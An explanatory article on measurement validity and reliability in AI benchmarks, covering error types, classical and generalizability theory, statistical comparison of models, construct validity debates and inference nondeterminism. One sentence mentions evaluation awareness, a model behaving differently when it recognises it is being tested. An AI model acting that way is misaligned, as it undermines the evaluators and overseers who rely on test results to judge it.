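# Validity and reliability in the quantitative assessment of general-purpose AI systems

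## Accuracy and consistency in measurement

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant built on a large language model, can do many kinds of task. Much of what people believe about these systems rests on tests, which developers run before a release and whose scores companies look at before they buy. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classing a model by its systemic risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each question or task is an item, and the usual result is the share of items the system gets correct.

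Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it and nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people conclude from a score. A score can stay the same across repeated measurements and still reflect something other than what people take it to mean.

The terms "validity" and "reliability" come from psychology and education, where researchers have been trying to improve tests of human intelligence for over a century. Their use in AI is much more recent. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

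### Two faulty tests

Suppose a model can solve exactly 50 out of every 100 problems of some kind, and two laboratories each build a test to measure this. The first test, run three times, gives 70, 70 and 70. The second gives 40, 50 and 60. The first is perfectly consistent but 20 points too high every time. The second is 10 points too low on one run and 10 points too high on another, but its mean is exactly right.

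The first test has systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction, so averaging can't remove it. The second has random error, which averages out over repetitions.

In practice, an evaluator does not know the true value. With the second test, the evaluator can still see a problem, because the same model cannot be at both 40 and 60. More runs would show how wide the scatter is and give a better estimate of the mean. When the results are 70, 70 and 70, no problem is visible. A hundredth run would give 70 again, and the repeated result would probably make the laboratory more confident. Evidence of the fault has to come from outside the test. The laboratory could build another test of the same ability in a different way, read through the items for an explanation, or compare the score with the model's record on real problems.

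Repetition is also limited because it exposes only the error that comes from whatever changed between runs. If a laboratory always words its instructions to the model the same way, a lucky or unlucky choice of wording affects every run alike and looks like systematic error. If the laboratory tries ten wordings, the same error appears as scatter in the results. The distinction between systematic and random error therefore depends partly on what the evaluator varies.

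Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, similarly pair reliability with repeatability and validity with accuracy, meaning closeness to the true value. This is enough for a bathroom scale, which can be checked against a standard kilogram, but no such object exists for an ability such as reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats this as the main difference between benchmarks and rulers, since a benchmark indirectly measures something abstract that has no definite metric. Evaluators can seldom compare a score with the true value, but they can assess how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score, which is why validity is defined in terms of evidence for a conclusion.

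### How a score comes about

A published score results from a series of decisions, each of which can introduce error. A small benchmark of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, illustrates these decisions.

Measurement starts with a construct, a property that the test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) borrow a scheme from political science with four levels: the background concept, or the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word; the systematized concept, or explicit definition; the measurement instrument; and the measurements themselves. They observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument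 without an explicit definition. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of researchers who ask crowdworkers to label a model's outputs as stereotyping or not, without first defining the term. Whatever the labellers object to then becomes the definition, which introduces a systematic error that later steps cannot correct.

The test items are another source of error. If all 20 problems were geometry, the score would be a skewed measure of mathematics, and rerunning the test would not correct it. Wrong entries in the answer key have a similar effect, as does contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The selection of items also introduces chance. Each of the 20 items is worth five points, so a selection that happened to include two more problems that suit the model would raise its score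 by ten points. This error is random across possible selections, but everyone who uses a published benchmark gets the same selection, so rerunning the test cannot reveal the error.

The evaluator then writes the prompt, the text that puts each problem to the model, and sets up the harness, the software that presents the items, collects the model's answers and scores them. A prompt that confuses the model lowers its score on every run. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and too little of it leads to underestimates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Best Practice* against adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final score, which it counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The adjustments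 fit those particular items, and the score comes out too high. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and reporting results only on the rest. On a benchmark of 20 problems, that would leave four to six, each worth 17 to 25 percentage points, so removing the systematic error would introduce a large random one.

Results also vary by chance from one run to the next, because language models normally pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As the International Network notes, answers are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero, because of factors such as how a provider's computers group requests into batches. Running each item several times shows how large this variation is. Repeating items does not help if the provider serves a compressed version of the model that performs worse, if the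 model finds the answers on the internet, or if it behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

Grading is simple when the answer is a number or a letter. For a written proof, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge model adds random error if it passes a proof once and fails the same proof the next time, and systematic error if it always prefers the first of two answers it reads. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, point out that such a systematic bias can be reliable, in which case an analysis of reliability won't detect it. The International Network's guide recommends comparing the judge model's grades with human grades on a representative sample of answers. The guide also warns that once evaluators have decided to automate the grading, they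 drift towards constructs that a machine can easily score.

The rule for combining repeated attempts determines what a score means. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the evaluator allows four independent attempts. The mean over all attempts is about 50 per cent. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of the four attempts succeeds, the expected score is 94 per cent. If all four must succeed, it is 6 per cent. All three scores are correct, but a reader may mistake one for another, as when a buyer who needs a dependable system relies on the 94 per cent figure.

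An evaluator can report a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark or estimate its accuracy on similar items, which a 2026 NIST report, AI 800-3, calls generalized accuracy. The report uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how to estimate generalized accuracy and state the uncertainty. This uncertainty is greater than for accuracy on the benchmark's own items because it includes the variation from which items happened to be selected.

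The last step is to draw a conclusion from the score. Suppose the model solved 15 of the 20 problems. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two conclusions that someone might draw from good olympiad results. One is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The other is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The score and its errors are the same in both cases, but the second conclusion needs much more evidence. Textbook and olympiad problems call for overlapping techniques, whereas human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for which olympiad problems are poor evidence.

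*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by the same team, examines which claims a high score on the GPQA benchmark can support. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65 per cent of them right. The brief finds that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The broader claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences would need more evidence, such as results on questions in medicine and engineering and on questions with open answers. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. The brief calls these ratings subjective, and another team might well change one or two of them. The ordering is harder to dispute, because each claim includes the one before it and adds something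 that the questions did not test.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

If validity is a matter of evidence, it helps to know what the evidence looks like. Five kinds come up again and again in work on AI tests:

- Content evidence concerns whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct. A coding benchmark made up only of short Python puzzles covers little of what software engineers do.
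- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should do well on another.
- Discriminant evidence is the absence of close agreement with measures of something else. If a test of harmlessness ranks models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, it may be measuring little besides overall capability.
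- Predictive evidence is a link between the score and a later outcome. A model's coding score should help to forecast how often programmers keep the code it writes for them.
- External evidence concerns whether the result holds outside the test. A model that answers medical exam questions should still give correct answers when patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

Predictive and external validity overlap, but external validity is broader. It concerns any change of setting, while predictive evidence needs a definite outcome that people can record later.

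Authors also group the kinds of validity differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats them all as aspects of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues keep construct validity as one kind among several and add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. The labels matter little, but a benchmark can have evidence for one kind of validity and lack it for another, so a claim that a test has been "validated" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

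### Why generality makes measurement harder

A spam filter, unlike a general-purpose AI system, has one job, and the emails it will face look much like last month's. An evaluator can draw a thousand of last month's emails at random, count the filter's mistakes, and use the error rate to estimate the future one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that little explicit measurement theory is necessary in such a setting, because the whole problem is one of statistical estimation. There is still sampling error, and the emails may change, but evaluators don't have to argue about what "filtering spam" means.

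People use general-purpose AI systems to write code, draft letters, plan meals and discuss their health, and next year they will use them for things that nobody has listed. Because the full range of uses is unknown, developers can't test a random sample of it. They tend to test abstract skills such as reasoning instead, in the hope that these will help across many uses. Salaudeen and colleagues say in their brief that a valid test of such a skill is much harder to design than a test of one specific task.

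Raji and colleagues described this problem early, in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. They criticised the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted objects and then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

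Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite, and that its contents were chosen by someone at a particular time and place for a particular purpose. A high score is therefore evidence about those contents and whatever resembles them. Calling the benchmark "general" assumes that it resembles everything else, which would need to be shown. Adding more items does not answer the objection, because a larger dataset still leaves things out. They prefer benchmarks for tasks that their makers define and put in context, along with other methods, such as audits and close study of a system's errors.

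Measurement is harder when the construct is contested. Two evaluators may agree on how a model performs and still disagree about whether it reasons, because they define reasoning differently. Yet evaluators cannot drop such abstract terms, because they describe what users care about. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics because they would like it to file taxes, price insurance or teach children, and that they care about a benchmark score only as a sign of this ability.

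Generality also makes it harder to show that a system cannot do something dangerous than to show that it can. One success is enough to show the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong examples or prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this possibility as a reason why it is hard to rule out a dangerous ability with high confidence.

The 2021 argument seems right that no benchmark is general merely because its makers call it so, but it is less clear that narrow tests can never be evidence of broad ability. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that training methods which improve results on several benchmarks have also tended to improve results on new tasks, and that nobody could build a separate test for every claim. They prefer to ask which claims the existing scores support. The main question is how strongly performance on different tasks is correlated.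 A modest sample of tasks can stand in for the rest if a model that is good at some tasks is nearly always good at the others, but it may mislead badly if the model's abilities are uneven. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) addresses part of this empirical question by checking patterns of agreement across 56 benchmarks.

Official bodies have meanwhile moved some way towards the position of Raji and colleagues. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cites their paper on the gap between test settings and the real world. In August 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), NIST published a draft framework to help organisations build assessments around their own purposes, in place of one-size-fits-all tests. Such assessments address a definite question but give up the claim to generality, and organisations can no longer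 easily compare their scores.

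## What measurement theory says about test scores

Much of the theory of test error that psychologists and education researchers developed also applies to AI, because it starts from just a table of results. Truong and Koyejo call this table the response matrix. Each row is a system, each column is an item, and each cell holds that system's result on that item. Evaluators have to decide what a row represents. When a model works with tools, a row usually represents the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so the score partly reflects the scaffold.

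### True score and error

Classical test theory begins with one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero over repetitions and is uncorrelated with the true score. The name "true score" is misleading because it means the average a system would get over endless repetitions of the same test, not the system's real standing on the construct. In the earlier example, a model that could solve half the problems scored 70 on all three runs, so its true score in classical theory is 70. The true score includes any systematic error, so nothing derived from this equation can detect that error.

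Since the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between systems:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 6 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the test's reliability is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8. For a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same test with the same size of error has a reliability of 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31. Reliability therefore depends on the group of systems tested as well as on the test, and a benchmark's makers can raise it by including some old, weak models.

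Unreliable measures also weaken correlations. If the errors of two tests are unrelated, they add to the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what the scores have in common. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If two measures have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, their observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.63. At these reliabilities, even two tests of the same ability could not have an observed correlation above 0.79. A modest correlation between a benchmark and a real outcome may therefore mean that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, or only that one of the two measures is noisy. Researchers can correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but only if the errors in the two measures are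 unrelated. If the same judge model grades both tests, its errors can affect both sets of scores in the same way and raise the correlation instead.

### Comparing two models

If models A and B take the same 200-item test, and A gets 144 correct (72 per cent) and B gets 136 (68 per cent), A may be better, or these items may happen to suit it.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a result. For a share p of correct answers on n unrelated items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.2 points for A and 3.3 for B. If each model had taken its own set of items, the two errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gap would be √(3.2² + 3.3²) = 4.6 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points.

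But the models took the same items, and their results item by item contain more information:

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| A wrong | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The models did equally well on 160 items, so the difficulty of those items has no effect on the gap. We can score each item +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 8/200, or 4 points, as before. The variance is 40/200 − 0.04² = 0.198, so the standard error is √(0.198/200) = 3.1 points and the margin is about 6 points. Pairing the results cuts the margin by almost a third without adding any items.

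On only 40 items did one model succeed where the other failed, with A correct on 24 and B on 16. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least this uneven about 27 per cent of the time. The margin of error is larger than the gap between the models, so the test does not show that A is better.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies these standard methods to tests of language models. Besides pairing, it recommends a power analysis, which evaluators use beforehand to check whether a test is large enough to answer the question. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the margin would shrink to 4 points at about 480 items. That would be too few to detect a real gap of 4 points reliably, because chance would push the observed gap below the margin about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 970 items.

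These figures assume that the items are unrelated, and often they are not. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same problem in five languages. If a passage suits model A, all five questions tend to favour A, and the fifth adds little to what the other four have shown. For groups of m items, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × correlation within groups

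where the correlation is that of the item-by-item differences between the models. Suppose the 200 items form 40 groups of five and this correlation is 0.3. The factor is 2.2, which makes the 200 items worth about 91 unrelated ones, and the margin goes back up from 6 points to 9. At a correlation of 1 the test would in effect have 40 items and a margin of about 14 points. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which estimate this effect from the results themselves.

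Running a test again reduces only one of the two kinds of noise in its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Suppose that model A would always solve 120 of the 200 items, never solve 32, and solve the other 48 half the time. With one answer per item, the standard error of its score is 3.2 points. With ten answers per item it is 2.7, and further answers hardly change it, because nearly all the remaining error is data noise. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 items, data noise does not count, and ten answers per item reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to about 0.5. For multiple-choice items that a model answers without reasoning first, Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, the company's summary of Miller's paper,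 suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter as the score, which often removes prediction noise altogether.

Published margins of error often cover only part of the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that some benchmark makers give no margin, while others count only the variation between reruns of the same items. Messing advises readers to treat a margin based only on reruns as a lower bound.

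The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that benchmarks often have too few items for this approximation. They accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items, but find that on small, specialized ones it usually makes margins of error far too narrow.

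If a model solves all 20 items of a test, for example, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, which wrongly implies that 20 items are enough to prove the model perfect. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a 95 per cent interval from 83 to 100 per cent. Bayesian methods, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, start from a range of plausible values and update it with the results. If every value is equally plausible at the start, the interval begins at 84 per cent.

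The objection is to the choice of formula, and both sides want evaluators to report uncertainty. The objection matters more as tests get harder to build, because a benchmark of expert-written problems may have only a few dozen items. In the comparison of A and B, the exact coin-toss calculation and the normal approximation lead to the same conclusion, even though the comparison depends on 40 items rather than 200.

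### Splitting the error by source

Classical theory puts all random error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits it by source. For a system that answers items under several prompts and has its answers marked by several graders, the model is

score = overall mean + system + item + prompt + grader + interactions + remainder

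The item term is an item's overall difficulty, and the grader term is a grader's overall severity. Both cancel out when the evaluator compares systems on the same items with the same graders, but interactions do not. In a system-item interaction, an item suits one system better than others. In a system-grader interaction, a grader favors one system more than other graders do, perhaps because that system writes long answers and the grader rewards length.

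Suppose that g graders each mark the answers to all n items. Every mark contains a system-item effect, which differs from item to item, so averaging over n items divides its variance by n. Every mark also contains a system-grader effect. With a single grader, this effect is the same number in all n marks, and the average of n copies of a number is that number. Only additional graders, whose effects partly offset each other, can reduce it. Leaving the prompt aside, the error variance in a comparison of systems is therefore

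V(system × item)/n + V(system × grader)/g + V(remainder)/(n × g)

As n grows, the outer terms shrink towards zero and the middle one stays where it is. With one grader, reliability can never exceed

V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × grader))

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that this ceiling follows from standard algebra, yet adding items remains the usual response to noisy results. To see its effect, take a test marked out of 100, with invented variances of 16 for systems, 400 for system-item interaction, 4 for system-grader interaction and 600 for the remainder. The reliability is then:

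| Items | 1 grader | 2 graders | 4 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The system-grader variance limits how much adding items can reduce error, even though it looks negligible beside the other two sources of error. Increasing a test from 100 items to 1,000 is well worthwhile, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 with one grader reduces error less than adding a second grader to the 1,000-item test, and requires five times as many marks.

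The same limit applies to score differences, measured in points. Anand's minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), is the smallest gap between two systems that can be distinguished from noise. In this example, a test with one grader can't detect gaps below 5.5 points, however many items it has. Anand prefers this figure to reliability because it doesn't depend on how much the chosen systems differ. It can also be estimated more precisely. In Anand's data, its uncertainty was about 7 per cent either way, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems exceeded 100 per cent.

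The same derivation applies to prompts and harnesses as well as graders. If every system answers under one prompt or one harness, adding items does not reduce the error from the interaction between system and prompt, or system and harness. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out by typing commands to a computer. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By the formula above, this alone gives a margin of nearly 10 points on the gap between two models run under the same harness. The leaderboard's own margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's separated none.

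Adding more items can make a reported margin of error more misleading. Messing took data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and had three judge models grade the matches under five prompts. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. With 100 matches, 95 per cent intervals from a single combination contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around that combination's result.

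Whether an interaction counts as error depends on the conclusion being drawn. If a company only wants to know how a system does with the grader it will keep using, that grader's peculiarities are part of what it needs to measure. They become error if the company concludes that the system's answers are better in general. A lenient grader raises every system's score without changing the ranking, but it distorts absolute claims, such as that a system gives safe answers 94 per cent of the time. Messing's analysis includes the general severity of graders but, as Messing acknowledges, omits the system-grader interaction. Anand's centres on that interaction, so it is better suited to comparing systems.

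The theory is most useful for planning. The evaluator runs a small pilot that varies everything that might affect the score, estimates the variance from each source, and calculates which addition would reduce the error most. Sometimes the best addition is more items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader, Messing found that differences between items made up about 80 per cent of the error variance and the prompt terms under 3 per cent. Spending the budget on asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the pilot's plan, which was to add items until the pool of 200 ran out and only then vary the prompt.

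### Validity as an argument

Everything so far concerns random error, and validity has no comparable formula. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and another psychologist, Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, validation means building an argument from the score to a conclusion, with different evidence for different steps.

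*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that presented the four levels of measurement, shows how to find the step that has failed. Its main example is a measure of how much text in a model's outputs demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every meaning of "demeaning". To get a systematized concept, the researchers choose particular groups, such as women and people over 40, and list linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The quantity to measure is the total number of times these patterns occur. The instrument consists of annotators, written guidelines and a procedure for adding up the counts. Applying it to a sample of outputs produces the measurements.

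Errors can now enter through either the definition or the instrument. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is at fault, and better annotators won't help. Disabled people might add that the list should include calling them "inspirational", which a machine learning researcher could easily miss. If a bug drops one pattern from the sum, the fault is in the instrument. Comparisons with other measures help to tell these errors apart. If a classifier built for the same patterns gives very different results, one of the instruments is at fault, because both use the same definition. If the other measure uses a different definition, the disagreement may come from the definitions or the instruments.

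The same scheme explains why scores for "mathematical reasoning" can differ even when none of them is noisy. Wallach and colleagues note that the makers of the MATH benchmark connect mathematical reasoning with problem-solving abilities, while the makers of FrontierMath connect it with possible contributions to mathematical research. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, and both results could be right.

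The paper also answers objections from practitioners. Some say that current tests are flawed but more or less work, and the paper argues that this is no longer enough as systems come into wider use. Others already check their instruments against labelled data. According to the paper, this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and the labels themselves may be poor. It concedes that adopting the framework would take a lot of work. These replies are reasonable but rest on argument and worked examples. Comparing benchmarks built with and without an explicit definition would give stronger evidence that the work is worthwhile.

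Salaudeen and colleagues begin at the other end, with the conclusion that someone wants to draw. They ask whether it concerns a construct or a criterion, which is something that one can measure directly. They also ask whether the test measured that very thing or something else. The answers determine which evidence matters most, as three conclusions from a high score on the science benchmark GPQA illustrate:

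| Conclusion | Relation to the test | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | The test measures this directly | The items cover the subject, and the result holds in other settings |
| The model would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | Another measurable result | GPQA scores predict exam results |
| The model can reason scientifically | A construct | The parts of the test fit the structure of the construct, and scores agree with other measures of it and differ from measures of unrelated things |

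This approach allows a score to be useful even when nobody agrees on what it measures. If olympiad results reliably predict results in linear algebra, a buyer who needs linear algebra can rely on them without defining "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues would want the definition first. The pragmatic view seems right for a narrow decision, and it makes use of the many existing benchmarks. But a correlation can break down when conditions change, for instance when developers start training models on olympiad problems. A user who doesn't know why the two results are correlated has little basis for judging when they will stop being so.

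### Why data alone cannot identify the construct

Researchers need to define what a test is meant to measure, because scores alone do not show what it measures. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers say that it measures general artificial intelligence, and cite as evidence that models which do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs. But if the other benchmarks do not measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench does not either. They might all measure little more than the amount of computation used to train each model.

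Correlations between test scores don't by themselves show what the tests have in common. Suppose that every pair among four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6. A statistical model with one hidden factor reproduces these correlations exactly if each benchmark has a loading (strength of connection to the factor) of √0.6, or about 0.77. The model fits equally well whether the factor is reasoning ability, training computation or practice with exam questions. Factor analysis, the method that looks for such hidden factors, can show how many are needed to explain the correlations, but researchers have to decide what those factors represent.

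Separating the rival explanations requires other evidence, such as a comparison of models trained with equal computation, or a result that a reasoner should achieve and a well-drilled exam taker should not. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such expected connections a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test gains support when risky predictions come true. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit network for AI constructs vital but still missing.

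### The dispute over psychometrics

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has dealt with such problems the longest, and researchers disagree about how much AI evaluation should borrow from it. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues for borrowing a great deal because, if a few constructs underlie performance on many tasks, measuring those constructs would let evaluators predict performance on tasks that nobody has tried. For example, a system with excellent communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving should do well as a medical assistant, even in forms of practice that do not exist yet.

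They add that constructs could explain failures as well as predict them, and that psychometrics offers established ways to check a test's quality. One psychometric tool, item response theory, estimates a system's ability and the difficulty of test items on a common scale, so evaluators can replace leaked items and still compare results.

The argument for prediction relies on research with people, in whom cognitive ability predicts school grades and personality predicts job satisfaction. Whether machines have a similarly small set of stable constructs is an empirical question. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three factors, which its researchers named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This is encouraging evidence of structure, though the doubts above apply to the names.

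Sühr and colleagues argue that tests designed for people lose their meaning on machines. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their technical argument uses measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

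P(answers | trait level, group) = P(answers | trait level)

In the simplest model, the score on an item is a constant, plus the level of the trait times a loading, plus noise. If the constants or loadings differ between people and language models, equal totals do not indicate equal levels of the trait. Sühr and colleagues say that researchers must test for such differences statistically before they interpret a language model's score as they would a person's.

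Comparing human and model scores on personality questionnaires can be very misleading, because a model can get humanlike scores even when its answers contradict each other. On one widely used questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5, average human scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. The questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring for the opposites. A model that strongly agrees with everything therefore gets 5 on one and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the range of the human averages. Sühr and colleagues report that even some larger models behave like this.

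The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving human tests to machines unchanged. They note that reversing the order of questions can substantially change a model's answers, and that speed, a sign of intelligence in people, mostly indicates that an AI model is small. Sühr and colleagues accept that new tests might build on psychometric methods. The groups disagree about how much to assume at the start. Wang and colleagues assume, as is common in behavioural science, that a few constructs explain a wide range of behaviour. Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's overall score without making it more intelligent in any ordinary sense.

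Both groups also find the notion of a population hard to apply to language models. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults. It is unclear whether a language model corresponds to one person or to many, because a prompt can make it play different characters. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be, since thousands of published models descend from a few originals. However, researchers can do things with a model that they can't do with a person, such as repeating a question with the answers in a different order, or controlling what the model has learned.

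These difficulties affect some parts of psychometrics more than others. The formulas for random error need repeated scores and a decision about what to generalize over, but no theory of the machine's mind. Claims about hidden traits need much stronger assumptions. Rankings may need weaker ones. Sühr and colleagues discuss the view that benchmarks work well as competitions even if they measure nothing in particular. When researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' ranking held but their accuracy changed. Sühr and colleagues reply that such stability depends on the models having had the same training data, which is rarely true of commercial systems and never true in comparisons with people.

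### What only data can settle

Measurement theory gives the form of each error term, but its size has to be measured. For example, reliability with one grader always has a ceiling, and the ceilings Anand measured ranged from 0.60 for scoring single answers to 0.99 for choosing the better of two. One grader is enough at 0.99 but not at 0.60. Evaluators can only find out which case applies by grading the same answers many times.

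A study can also miss a source of error it intended to measure. Anand had each judge model grade every answer three times, but at first the service relaying the requests returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. The formulas would not have revealed the fault, which Anand found only because each reply carried an identifier.

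The formulas are even less able to show whether a test covers the whole construct. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, which uses innocent-looking words in place of slurs. More items of the existing kinds, more prompts and more graders would make the benchmark's scores more precise but would not reveal the gap. To find it, someone has to compare the items with the hate speech that people actually write.

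## Repeating the same test over runs, days and versions

The most direct way to measure random error is to give the same system the same test more than once under the same conditions. This is simple, but expensive when a single run costs thousands of dollars, and until recently few evaluators did it. The available results show that scores vary more than most published tables suggest, and that how much they vary depends heavily on the kind of task.

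### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

The problem starts with rounding, which can make the value of a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰. The result is 0, because 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. If the computer first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model computes a great many sums for every token.

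*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), attributes variation in the order in which software adds numbers mainly to the changing load on the provider's servers. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although no information passes between users. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because graphics chips work in parallel and combine results as they finish, but according to the paper, the calculations in a typical language model hardly ever depend on which part finishes first.

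Most of these rounding differences have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can put the other one first. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a Thinking Machines experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the next token, 992 runs produced one token and 8 produced another, and by the end there were 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

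The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have added a similar fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports their own tests, in which running the same prompt 50 times gave up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can use this mode, but those who use a provider's service usually have no such option.

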